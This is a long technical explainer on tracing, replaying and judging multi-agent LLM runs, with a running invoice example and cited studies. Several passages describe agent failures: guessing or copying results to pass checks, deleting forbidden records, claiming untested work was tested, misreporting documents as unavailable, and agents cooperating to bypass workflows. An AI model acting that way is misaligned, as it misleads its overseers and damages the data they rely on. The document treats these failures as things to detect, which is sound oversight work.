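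| Full text in a separate store | Large | The owner can restrict access separately | The text, if the store deletes it before the trace |

Full prompts take up a lot of space because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls and the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens each time. Recording every input in full stores 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 40,000. A separate store can instead save each message once, under its hash, and each span can list the hashes of the messages sent in that call. This preserves every input in about a tenth of the space.

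Hashes can show whether two texts are identical but not whether they mean the same thing. If the planner summarises the user's request, the summary has a different hash whether or not it is accurate. Hashes also give short texts little protection. A computer can hash all ten million possible invoice totals below €100,000 in seconds and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this.

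OpenTelemetry also describes an optional hook, a piece of the developer's own code that receives the text before the tracing library records it. The hook can upload the text to a separate store or remove bank details from it. But a redaction rule that masks every amount of money would also hide the dollar signs that explain why the invoice total was wrong.

### Keeping every run or a sample

Busy web services usually keep only a fraction of their traces. That works when the same fault appears thousands of times a day, but an agent team may handle far fewer requests and fail in a different way each time. Suppose the invoice team handles 1,000 requests a month and ten fail. If the owner keeps traces for a random 10% of runs, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all ten failures.

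With tail sampling, the system waits until a run has finished and keeps it if it meets a rule, such as containing an error or costing an unusual amount. A cost rule would catch an agent that repeats the same step, but neither rule would catch the invoice failure, which looked like an ordinary success. If the company's accountant typically takes two weeks to notice a wrong total, the owner should keep every run for more than two weeks before deleting most of the successful ones.

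Sampling also has to apply to whole runs. If three agents each independently record a random 10% of runs, only one run in a thousand will be recorded in full. To avoid this, the first agent decides whether to keep the run and sends that decision to the others with the trace identifier.

Gaps can also be accidental. An empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry pointed out in November 2026. A simple safeguard is to count incoming requests and compare that number with the number of traces that arrive. Long-running agents can also send a regular signal to show that they are still working.

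### Recording from inside or outside the program

Developers can add tracing to an agent's code or observe the agent from outside. According to Greptime (2026), adding one line of Python is enough to record every call a program makes through OpenAI's SDK, though the developer must separately turn on recording of prompts and replies. Developers usually have to write their own code to record phases, agents' roles and handoffs, because that information exists only in the application.

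OpenTelemetry can observe agents from the outside using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. Its eBPF tool reached version 1.0 on 30 October 2026. The tool needs no change to the agent's source code, which makes it the practical choice for a program that the team cannot rebuild. It can also read encrypted traffic and pass trace identifiers between services. OpenTelemetry lists calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models, including their content, among the traffic the tool can record, and a later list adds MCP calls.

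A tool that observes agents from outside can record only what their network traffic reveals. If the planner and coder run in the same program, for example, it can detect two calls to a model provider but not which agent made each one, and it misses any message that the planner passes to the coder in memory. OpenTelemetry advises developers to use code hooks for custom spans and attributes specific to an application. Automatic capture also raises a privacy concern, because it can collect prompts that the agent's developers deliberately kept out of their own logs.

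A team can combine the two methods, using eBPF to cover every external call and a few code hooks to label agents, phases and messages. It then has to check for duplicates, because a hook and eBPF may both record the same model call and double its apparent cost.

### What separate monitoring of each agent misses

Even complete records of each agent can miss a failure that arises between agents. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) observes that most monitoring methods analyse agents one at a time. Its own system logs, in a single sequence, when the application and each agent start and finish, and every model call and tool use in between, with durations, token counts and the text that the models produced. A detector then looks for unusual patterns across the whole sequence. The researchers acknowledge that the system is not designed to catch errors in checking, such as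 a reviewer approving a wrong result.

Suppose halfway through the invoice task, the user asks the team to leave out a subsidiary's invoices. The planner writes a second version of the requirements and sends it only to the coder, so the reviewer still has the first. The coder removes the subsidiary's invoices. The reviewer reports that invoices are missing, and the coder puts them back. The final total is wrong, even though each agent followed its instructions and the run showed normal costs and no errors.

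Every agent step needs an attribute that records which version of the goal it used, so that the conflict is visible. The planner's and coder's steps would be labelled version 2 and the reviewer's version 1. An orchestrator could compare the numbers during the run and stop the reviewer before it gave its verdict.

The version should come from the text that the model received. A log of delivered messages is not enough, because a program may shorten a long conversation and drop the new requirements before the next model call. Two agents may also understand the same text differently. One may take "this month's invoices" to mean those issued this month, and the other those due this month. The team can ask each agent to restate the goal before it starts, then record the answer. This uses some extra tokens and will not catch every misunderstanding.

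Agents can also interfere with each other through the files they share. *You Cannot Manage What You Cannot See*, a practitioner's account of running several agents, describes a system that checks whether one agent has changed a file another was about to read, and whether two agents have claimed the same task. The table lists what a team would need to record to run these checks and answer other common questions.

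| Question about a failed run | What the trace has to contain |
|---|---|
| Did all the agents work towards the same goal? | The version of the goal in each model call's input |
| Did each message arrive complete? | The same message identifier and hash at both ends |
| Did an agent ignore an objection? | The full objection, and the input and output of the recipient's next model call |
| Did an agent do what it announced? | Its announcement and the tool calls that followed, with arguments and results |
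| Did two agents overwrite each other's work? | A hash of each file at every read and write |
| What did the reviewer check? | The requirements it received, the tests it ran and their results |
| What changed since the last good run? | The model that answered, the agent's version and a hash of its standing instructions |

A trace can also reveal that a message was never sent. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the lead agents reported documents as "not provided" when they had never requested them. Their final reports alone would have suggested that the documents were unavailable. A trace of all messages would show that no request was made, provided that it covered every channel the agents could use.

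### Agents run by other organisations

All of this works only if the owner can instrument every agent, but agents that connect through A2A don't have to reveal their internal workings to one another. If another company supplies the reviewer, the invoice team can record the request it sent, each change in the Task's status, the messages that came back and the final Artifact. The team can't see which tests the reviewer ran unless the reviewer reports them.

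In an OpenTelemetry trace, the remote reviewer's work may appear as a single long `invoke_agent` span with nothing beneath it, so ten minutes of careful testing would look the same as ten minutes of failed retries. The name of the model's provider can also be wrong, since requests may pass through an intermediary. According to OpenTelemetry's documentation, this field reflects only the best knowledge of the software that fills it in.

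The companies can also agree to link their traces. The invoice team would send its trace identifier with each request, and the supplier would store its own private trace under that identifier for an agreed period. After a failure, engineers on both sides could find the matching records and exchange only the relevant spans. The customer can also require the reviewer to return a list of the requirements it checked, with a result for each. This list would have shown immediately that the reviewer was using the old version. However, the list is the supplier's own report, so the customer cannot independently confirm that the tests took place.

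### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes the trace is missing, for instance because someone has copied the agents' report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out from the text alone which agent wrote which passage. The method, implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking that hides a faint statistical pattern in the agents' choice of words, so it has to be in place when they write.

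A language model gives every possible next token a score and then picks one, favoring high scores. Under implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key that raises some scores slightly and lowers others. Which tokens benefit depends on the key and on the preceding text, so a reader notices nothing. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate a value *x*ⱼ(*a*) that measures how well the token at position *j* fits the pattern of agent *a*. One token proves very little, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens:

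*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊*w*₋₁(*a*)) / *w*

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch of text. A further statistical test is used to find points where the best-fitting agent's lead shifts, and these become the boundaries between passages. The researchers used windows of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words.

They tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, all running on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B and connected in a star, a chain or a tree. It assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing which agent wrote each token, without any hidden pattern to go on, were right for at most 32%. The new method beat the better of two existing watermarking methods, which used a separate key for each agent, by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from watermarking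 itself.

Nian and colleagues then removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a model which agent was responsible. Without the watermark, the model was right at most 4% of the time, as expected with no names to go on. When the watermark was used to recover which agent wrote what, the model was right 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 33% to 54% on watermarked transcripts that still had their names. Its accuracy in finding the step that went wrong improved by only 1 to 4 points. The watermark had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics, although a test with 100 problems of each kind could have missed a small loss.

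The pattern survives light editing. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by about 2%, and translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by about 5%. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unwatermarked text lowered it by about 6%. The researchers supplied the true boundaries between passages in these tests, so the loss could be larger in practice. They did not test deliberate attempts to erase or forge the pattern.

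The method requires every agent to take part, and its operator needs control over how the model picks tokens, which customers of commercial models usually lack. It also identifies only the agent that wrote the final wording. If an orchestrator rewrites everyone's contributions into one report, the report carries the orchestrator's pattern. In the invoice team, the method might correctly attribute a long script to the coder, but it couldn't trace the planner's mistake, because the planner left out a requirement and missing text can't carry a watermark.

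## Repeating a run and explaining why it differs

Suppose the trace shows that the planner left the currency conversion off its list. The owner of the invoice team rewrites the planner's instructions, sends the same request again and gets the right total. The new instructions may have fixed the problem, or the planner may have included the conversion by chance.

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent frameworks, with the model at temperature 0. They then restarted the 536 failed runs from scratch, up to three times each, without changing anything, and 37 of them succeeded. One of these tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. In the new run, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns instead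 of the required data. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

### Sampling and server load

A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*P*(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score. The program then draws a token at random. If there are two candidates with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the first 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the first, so the model ought to repeat itself exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for explaining agents' failures, warns that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting at all.

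Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different text. The main cause is changing server load, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

1. The server gathers requests that arrive together into a batch and processes them at once.
2. Depending on the size of the batch, its software divides long sums among the processor's cores in different ways.
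3. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
4. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one comes first. Every later token then builds on a different text.

Other customers' traffic can change an answer by changing the batch in which a request is processed. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same batch, processed twice, gives the same result, so the cause is not the random order in which processor cores finish their work, which many engineers had blamed.

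To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

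The fix is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, so that each one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations needed new kernels. For attention, the hardest of the three, the standard software splits 1,000 items evenly among the free cores, while the new kernel always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

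Deterministic output can cause a larger slowdown on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for it reduced the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. A more recent paper, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), almost removes the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and fixing only the few values that make a server switch between them as the batch changes. Each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used serving programs.

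Xin and colleagues also found that changing only the load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). A team of agents makes many calls, so the chance that at least one answer changes during a run is higher. If each of 20 calls had an independent 2.5% chance of a changed answer, about 40% of runs would contain at least one.

Deterministic kernels help only someone who controls the server, and a new processor or software version can still change the output. A simpler option for debugging is to run a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that runs replay exactly in this setup because no other requests share the batch.

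### Tools, timing and retries

A perfectly repeatable model would still behave differently if it received different input. Exchange rates move, web pages change, and a service may refuse a request that it accepted yesterday. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia's API had originally returned the requested data, but during the replay it returned a "too many requests" error.

The timing of messages can also change the result. Suppose the orchestrator runs two coders in parallel and passes their programs to the reviewer in the order they arrive. A delay of a few milliseconds can reverse that order, which changes the reviewer's prompt and may change which program it selects.

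Retries also make runs differ. In *MAESTRO*, a set of tests for multi-agent systems, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a retry after a failed quality check changes the pattern of calls. If the reviewer narrowly rejects a program in one run and narrowly accepts it in another, the first run has an extra round of coding and review.

### Silent model updates

A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its customers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation and interfaces of nine model providers. All nine offered some kind of versioned name, five documented a way to pin a fixed snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Setting the temperature to 0 or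 fixing a seed does not protect against this, because both settings only reduce randomness within one version of the model.

Pinning a snapshot is the obvious precaution, but it may not stop providers from changing hidden instructions, safety filters or the rules that route requests between models. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a request was the one described in its safety report.

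Customers can monitor an LLM API for changes themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These values fluctuate with server load, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results for each token. They then test whether the averages differ from earlier ones by more than random regrouping of the same measurements would produce.

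In tests on local models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost an estimated 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Monitoring 189 public endpoints for more than four months revealed 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. For the invoice team, a warning on the morning of a wrong total would at least be a reason to look beyond the planner's instructions.

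### Three standards of reproducibility

Two runs can count as the same in at least three senses, and the strictest is often unnecessary.

| Standard | What has to match | Purposes that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tokens | Every word that the models produce | Reproducing a failure exactly, testing the code around the agents, letting an outsider verify a result |
| Same pattern of interactions | Which agents and tools call one another, and often in what order | Auditing a procedure, forecasting cost and time, spotting unusual runs |
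| Same outcome | The final result, including any changes to files and databases | Everyday use |

A customer who wants the right total each month needs only the outcome to be the same in every run, which outcome consistency measures. A bank that must show its agents checked every payment against a sanctions list also needs the same pattern of actions, or at least the check, in every run.

An agent can reach the same decision in every run while calling its tools in different orders, and it can also reach different decisions while calling them in the same order. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran single agents repeatedly on made-up financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the data-quality cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. On three compliance cases, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B always called its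 tools in the same order but reached different decisions. When the test program could not find a decision in an agent's reply, it filled in a default, so the measured agreement on decisions may be too high.

Some of the differences mattered. In one case, Sonnet decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but only one run recorded a call to the tool that alerts a person. A test that compared only the decisions would have treated the three runs as identical.

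As with outcome consistency, a few runs can agree by luck. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, or 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Testers can therefore compare two systems only if they run both the same number of times.

### Comparing two patterns of calls

A trace makes it possible to measure how similar two runs are. Ma and colleagues treat each call from one agent to another as a directed link, or edge. Jaccard similarity compares the sets of edges, *E*₁ and *E*₂, that appear in the two runs:

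*J* = |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂| / |*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂|

This is the number of distinct edges that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ignores the order of the calls and how often each one occurs.

For order, they write each run as a sequence of calls, *S*₁ and *S*₂, and find the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of calls that appears in both runs in the same order, even if other calls come in between. Order similarity is its length divided by the length of the longer run:

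*L* = LCS(*S*₁, *S*₂) / max(|*S*₁|, |*S*₂|)

Suppose the orchestrator of the invoice team makes three calls in each of two runs.

- Run A: planner, coder, reviewer
- Run B: planner, reviewer, coder

Both runs contain the same three edges, so Jaccard similarity is 3/3 = 1. The longest common subsequence has two calls, such as planner and coder, so order similarity is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. A third run might go planner, coder, reviewer, coder, reviewer because the first program failed its review. That run's Jaccard similarity to run A would still be 1, but its order similarity would be 3/5 = 0.6.

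Neither score measures whether a difference is harmful. In run B the reviewer had no program to test, which is a serious fault. Swapping the independent requests for the invoices and the exchange rates would also give 0.67 but would be harmless. The scores are useful for choosing which pairs of runs to read.

Ma and colleagues applied both measures to 12 example systems, running each at least 20 times. Jaccard similarity averaged 0.86 and order similarity 0.65, so the same agents tended to call one another, but the order varied between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in single agents, which repeated their choice of actions more closely than the order of those actions. Part of the gap between the two averages comes from the measures, because most of the 12 systems had only three or four agents, which left few possible edges, and a single call is enough for an edge to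 count.

One system, a travel planner, scored 1.0 on both measures. Its software makes the agents speak in a fixed rotation, so the models don't affect the order. The agents' messages could still differ completely between runs. A fixed order is an easy way to remove one kind of variation from a procedure that has to be auditable.

The study also compared three designs on the same question-answering tasks. Average order similarity was 0.97 for CRAG, which retrieves documents and checks their relevance, 0.54 for Language Agent Tree Search, which explores several approaches, and 0.47 for Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan and then follows it step by step. These figures compare runs on different models, so they show how much each design's behavior depends on the model and are a poor guide to its consistency between runs on the same model. In Plan-and-Execute, for example, GPT-4o-mini behaved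 differently from the other models but was highly consistent between its own runs. Ma and colleagues also name CRAG among the systems whose order varied considerably between runs, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.97.

The study's models, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were already old when it appeared in January 2026. Newer models might give different averages, but the effect of a fixed rotation should carry over because it comes from the program.

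### Recording a run and replaying it

A team cannot make hosted models deterministic, but it can store their responses. Record and replay treats each response as an outside input, like a web page, and supplies the stored copy when the team repeats the run.

1. Pin the versions of the models, tools and standing instructions, and record the settings that the program actually sends. In Khatchadourian's experiment, the logs showed a temperature of 0 for Claude models, although the requests had left the setting out.
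2. Store every model call and tool call with its full request, its response and its position in the run. Luan and colleagues record the observed order separately from the dependencies between steps, because parallel steps could validly have happened in another order.
3. Save checkpoints, which are copies of the system's state at chosen moments. They should include conversations, files, databases, the clock and the state of any random-number generator.
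4. Restart from the beginning or from a checkpoint. Whenever an agent makes a call, compare its request with the recorded one and return the stored response if they match. If they do not, stop and report the difference.
5. At the chosen step, switch to live models and tools, and run the rest several times.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each response under a hash of its request, so a matching request retrieves it. A component that reads the current time will pass in the system's permissive mode, but strict mode stops and reports the event that differed.

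It is easy to underestimate how much state a checkpoint must save. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, by executing the code an agent had written earlier, without calling a model. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When the random-number generator was also reset before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were trivial, such as login tokens with different expiry times. If printed output is ignored, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them.

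Matching output can also hide a real difference. In one case, both replay methods printed the same text and left the same database rows, but one issued 20 different login tokens and the other issued the same token repeatedly. Liu and Lu then made both replays log out and try to use the original token. In the replay with 20 tokens, the original token still worked and could be used to add a playlist, while the other replay rejected it. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens outside the database, so a checkpoint of the database alone would have missed that list.

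A recorded run can serve as a test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) recorded six incidents, including one in which an agent sent an invoice in the wrong currency. Replaying every response reproduces the incident but cannot test a repair to the tool, because the repaired code never runs. Chawla and Koul therefore replayed only the model's first response and ran the tool and the following steps live. This test rejected the faulty tool and accepted the repaired one in all six incidents, whereas a test that replayed every response rejected both.

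*Chronicle* then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Of these, 82 changed what a tool did with the recorded input, and the tests caught 51 of those 82, including every change that let the unsafe action through. Recording added about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. However, the incidents had only three steps each, and simple programs stood in for the models. *Chronicle* also does not capture parallel tool calls, which many multi-agent systems use.

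Luan and colleagues tested replay with a real model and several agents. They replayed each failed run up to the step that human annotators had blamed for the failure, then let it continue live. The same failure came back 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they restarted the whole task. Replay's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it covered only two or three steps and about 26 points when it covered nine or more. They used a language model to judge whether two failures were the same, and a manual check of 72 of its judgments confirmed five mistakes.

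### When an earlier step changes

Stored responses show only what happened in the run that produced them. Suppose the owner replays the invoice run with one change, adding the currency conversion to the planner's list. The coder now sends its model a longer list, but the recording contains only the model's answer to the old one. If the replay returns that answer anyway, the coder writes the same faulty program and the repair appears not to work. If the replay requires each request to match the recorded one, it stops at the coder.

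Counting calls may not catch the problem. *Chronicle* raises an error if the agents make more or fewer calls to a recorded component than before, but it does not detect reordered calls. The coder in this example still makes one model call, so the count is unchanged. Tool calls have the same limitation, since a stored exchange rate for the dollar does not help if the repaired program requests the rate for the Swiss franc.

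Every step that depends on the changed one therefore has to run live. Live results vary, so one success is weak evidence, as the 37 accidental repairs show. The owner needs a comparison group of runs that continue from the same checkpoint with the old instructions. If three of ten such runs give the right total, and nine of ten do with the new instructions, the improvement is probably real. If the old and new instructions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time.

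The same technique can help identify the step that caused a failure. Either way, live steps need to run in a sandbox, because a repeated run could otherwise send a second payment or delete a file again.

### When variation is useful

Some researchers object that identical runs are not worth having. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a model that always chooses the most probable token may miss a correct solution that several varied attempts could find. Some of the paper's supporting figures are simulated, so it is more useful for its argument than for its measurements. The argument is consistent with the erratic system described earlier, which nearly always solved a task at least once in five attempts.

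Rabanser and colleagues accept that the value of consistency depends on the job. They contrast an agent that writes code in an automated release process, where users expect the same input to give the same output, with a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it offered the same ideas every time. An agent that can take different routes may also cope better with unexpected obstacles.

The objection is much weaker when the goal is to be able to repeat a chosen run rather than to force every run to be the same. A team can sample at a normal temperature, use a different seed for each attempt, and record the seeds. On a server with deterministic kernels, the attempts will then vary, but each can be repeated. Xin and colleagues replayed such seeded outputs exactly, even when other requests shared the server. Customers of hosted models can get much of the same benefit by storing the responses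 from every attempt, including the rejected ones, since a rejected attempt may contain the correct total that the reviewer failed to recognise.

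## Judging a run from its trace

Once a team has stored its runs, it has to decide which were good. Outcome scoring covers only what the system delivered, such as the invoice total and the state of the files afterwards. Process scoring covers the steps that produced that result, and white-box evaluation uses both.

### What the final answer leaves out

A correct invoice total can come from a bad run. The coder might guess an exchange rate and land within a cent of the right total. It might find the accountant's own figure in a shared folder and write a script that prints it. It might delete a duplicate invoice that makes the script crash, even though the company forbids changes to its records. All three runs would pass a check of the total. The team could also report that it has converted and tested everything when the reviewer never ran a test.

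*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one, the agent searched the repository, read the relevant file and answered. In the other, it gave the same correct answer from memory, without opening a file. The second method will fail silently once the code no longer matches what the model remembers. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) cites studies that found similar runs in benchmark results, with agents passing τ-bench tasks while breaking the required procedure and getting "lucky passes" on SWE-bench.

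Most failures in the MAESTRO tests gave no error signal. Ma and colleagues found that about 75% of the failed runs ended in a plausible but unusable answer.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified content | 47.6% | None |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% | None |
| Empty answer | 16.0% | Yes |
| Exception | 6.4% | Yes |
| Timeout | 1.9% | Yes |
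| Other | 0.5% | Yes |

The distinction between silent and visible failures is less clear than it appears in the table. One system replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country. One model classified this reply as an empty answer, which counts as visible, and another classified it as a wrong fact, which counts as silent. The failures came from three question-answering designs running on older models, so the proportions may differ in other systems.

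Ma and colleagues also saw runs in which one agent found the right answer, another kept rejecting it, and the system ran out of time. A judge that reads only the stored text may pass such a run because the text contains the correct answer.

The outcome check is worth improving before scoring the process. A program that compares a database's final state with the correct state will detect an incorrect refund amount, while a judge that reads only the agent's reply may miss it. Process scoring can then focus on skipped checks, forbidden actions and successes that are unlikely to recur.

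Here, "white-box" means being able to see the system's steps, but researchers who study neural networks also use it to mean being able to see the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply. Those numbers could provide evidence that no trace contains, such as whether the coder's model encoded the fact that an invoice was in dollars but failed to use it. Reading them requires access to the model's weights, which customers of hosted models lack, and interpreting them is difficult.

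### Fixed rules

The cheapest way to judge a process is to run a program that checks each trace against fixed rules. The program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same trace. The owner of the invoice team could start with four rules.

| Kind of rule | Rule for the invoice team | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | After any agent reads an invoice in a foreign currency, some agent calls `get_rate` | The lost currency conversion |
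| Forbidden call | No agent calls `write_file` or `delete_file` on the invoice folder | Damaged records |
| Order | The reviewer's last `run_tests` comes after the coder's last change to the script | Approval of an untested version |
| Grounding | Every exchange rate in the script appears in a result from `get_rate` | A guessed rate |

Elkoussy and Perez write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every point in the trace" and F means "at some later point", so the required-step rule becomes G(foreign_invoice → F get_rate). They give each rule a weight and calculate a compliance score:

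*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the four rules have weights of 3, 4, 2 and 1. The original failed run violates only the required-step rule, so it scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. It satisfies the grounding rule because a script without a conversion contains no exchange rate to check. A run that deletes an invoice but is otherwise perfect scores 0.6, which can seem tolerable despite the deletion. Failing any run that breaks a forbidden-call rule, whatever its average, is safer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly kept safety out of their overall score.

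Rules catch only the faults that someone anticipated. Mohammadi tested this on a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure for refunds. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, by changing one step of a correct run each time. A program with eight rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two. It missed runs that looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy, because no rule required that step. It also missed invented promises in the reply to the customer, because no rule checked the reply.

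### Comparing a run with a reference path

A team can record one correct run and measure how far others depart from it, instead of writing separate rules. Elkoussy and Perez use an edit distance, *d*, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one sequence of tool calls into the other. Adding, removing or replacing a call carries a penalty of 1, and using the right tool with different arguments carries a penalty of 0.5. They convert the distance into a score of e^(−*d*), so an exact match scores 1. They used this score to train a model, but it can also grade runs.

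Suppose the reference path for the invoice team is `read_invoices`, `get_rate`, `write_script`, `run_tests`. A run that omits `get_rate` produces a wrong total, but it has a distance of 1 and a score of 0.37. A run that calls `get_rate` before `read_invoices` gets the same exchange rate and is harmless, but it has a distance of 2, because two positions hold the wrong call, and a worse score of 0.14.

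Mohammadi found this problem in practice. A rule requiring the standard sequence of tools caught all 50 runs that had skipped the refund policy and raised no false alarms on the 100 scripted clean runs. A language model then ran the desk in 60 episodes. The original checks passed 47 of them, but the sequence rule flagged 27 of those 47. A rule tested only on runs that follow one script can therefore make no errors in testing and still reject more than half of a real agent's acceptable runs.

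One remedy is to require a particular order of steps only where it matters, such as testing after the last change. Another is to check progress towards subgoals. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a judge decides for each step which subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal is achievable at that point and whether the step advances it. An agent can then take an unusual route without losing marks, but judging progress this way usually requires a language model or a person.

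### Language models as judges

Some questions about a trace, such as whether the reviewer's tests covered the dollar invoices or whether the planner's list contains everything the user asked for, require reading comprehension. A model can answer them if it receives the trace and a precise instruction. For the invoice team, the instruction might be to list each requirement in the user's request and name the step that handled it, or write "none". This could expose the missing conversion even if nobody had anticipated it.

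In early tests, language models were poor at finding errors in traces. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces in a format based on OpenTelemetry. Four people experienced in software debugging marked 841 errors in them, from invented facts to exceeded rate limits. The researchers then asked language models to identify the type and location of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%, and some traces were too long for the models to read at once. These results date from May 2025, and newer models have replaced all those tested.

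Recent studies report that model judges agree with people much more closely on narrower questions. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gave agents half-finished computer tasks that contained an error, and a model judge decided whether each agent noticed it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied how cooperation between agents can bypass intended workflows, and its judge classified interactions between two agents. The table compares the judges' verdicts with human labels.

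| Study | What the judge decided | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent recognised the error | 245 runs | 92.2% | 0.77 |
| | Whether the run met each scoring criterion | 4,390 decisions | 90.5% | Not given |
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Whether the second agent acted, approved, refused or did nothing | 50 tasks | 98% | 0.97 |
| | Whether it was asked for the favor or volunteered | Tasks in which it did the favor | 92% | 0.83 |

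Models have improved since TRAIL, but these figures do not measure the improvement, because models in TRAIL had to identify both the type and the location of every error in a long trace. Locating errors remains difficult. In *ReCast* (2026), three recent models all identified the same step as the cause of failure in only 766 of 1,496 runs.

Even within a single study, a judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a phone, reports that its judge made no errors about whether an agent had tapped or swiped as required, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time about matters such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. Because a program can check most taps and tool calls, teams need judges mainly for questions like the one about summaries, on which judges are less accurate.

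Percentage agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If 95 of 100 runs are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time and finds no failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people each choose each verdict. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customer transactions, points out that most research tests whether a judge agrees with people and neglects what the judge misses. It cites earlier work in which judges evaluating single responses rejected fewer than 25% of the bad ones.

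### Testing the judge

A judge's recall is the share of faulty runs that it flags. A judge can have high recall simply because it flags many runs, good and bad. Mohammadi therefore paired each faulty run with the correct run it came from, and subtracted the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. A judge that cannot tell faulty runs from correct ones scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

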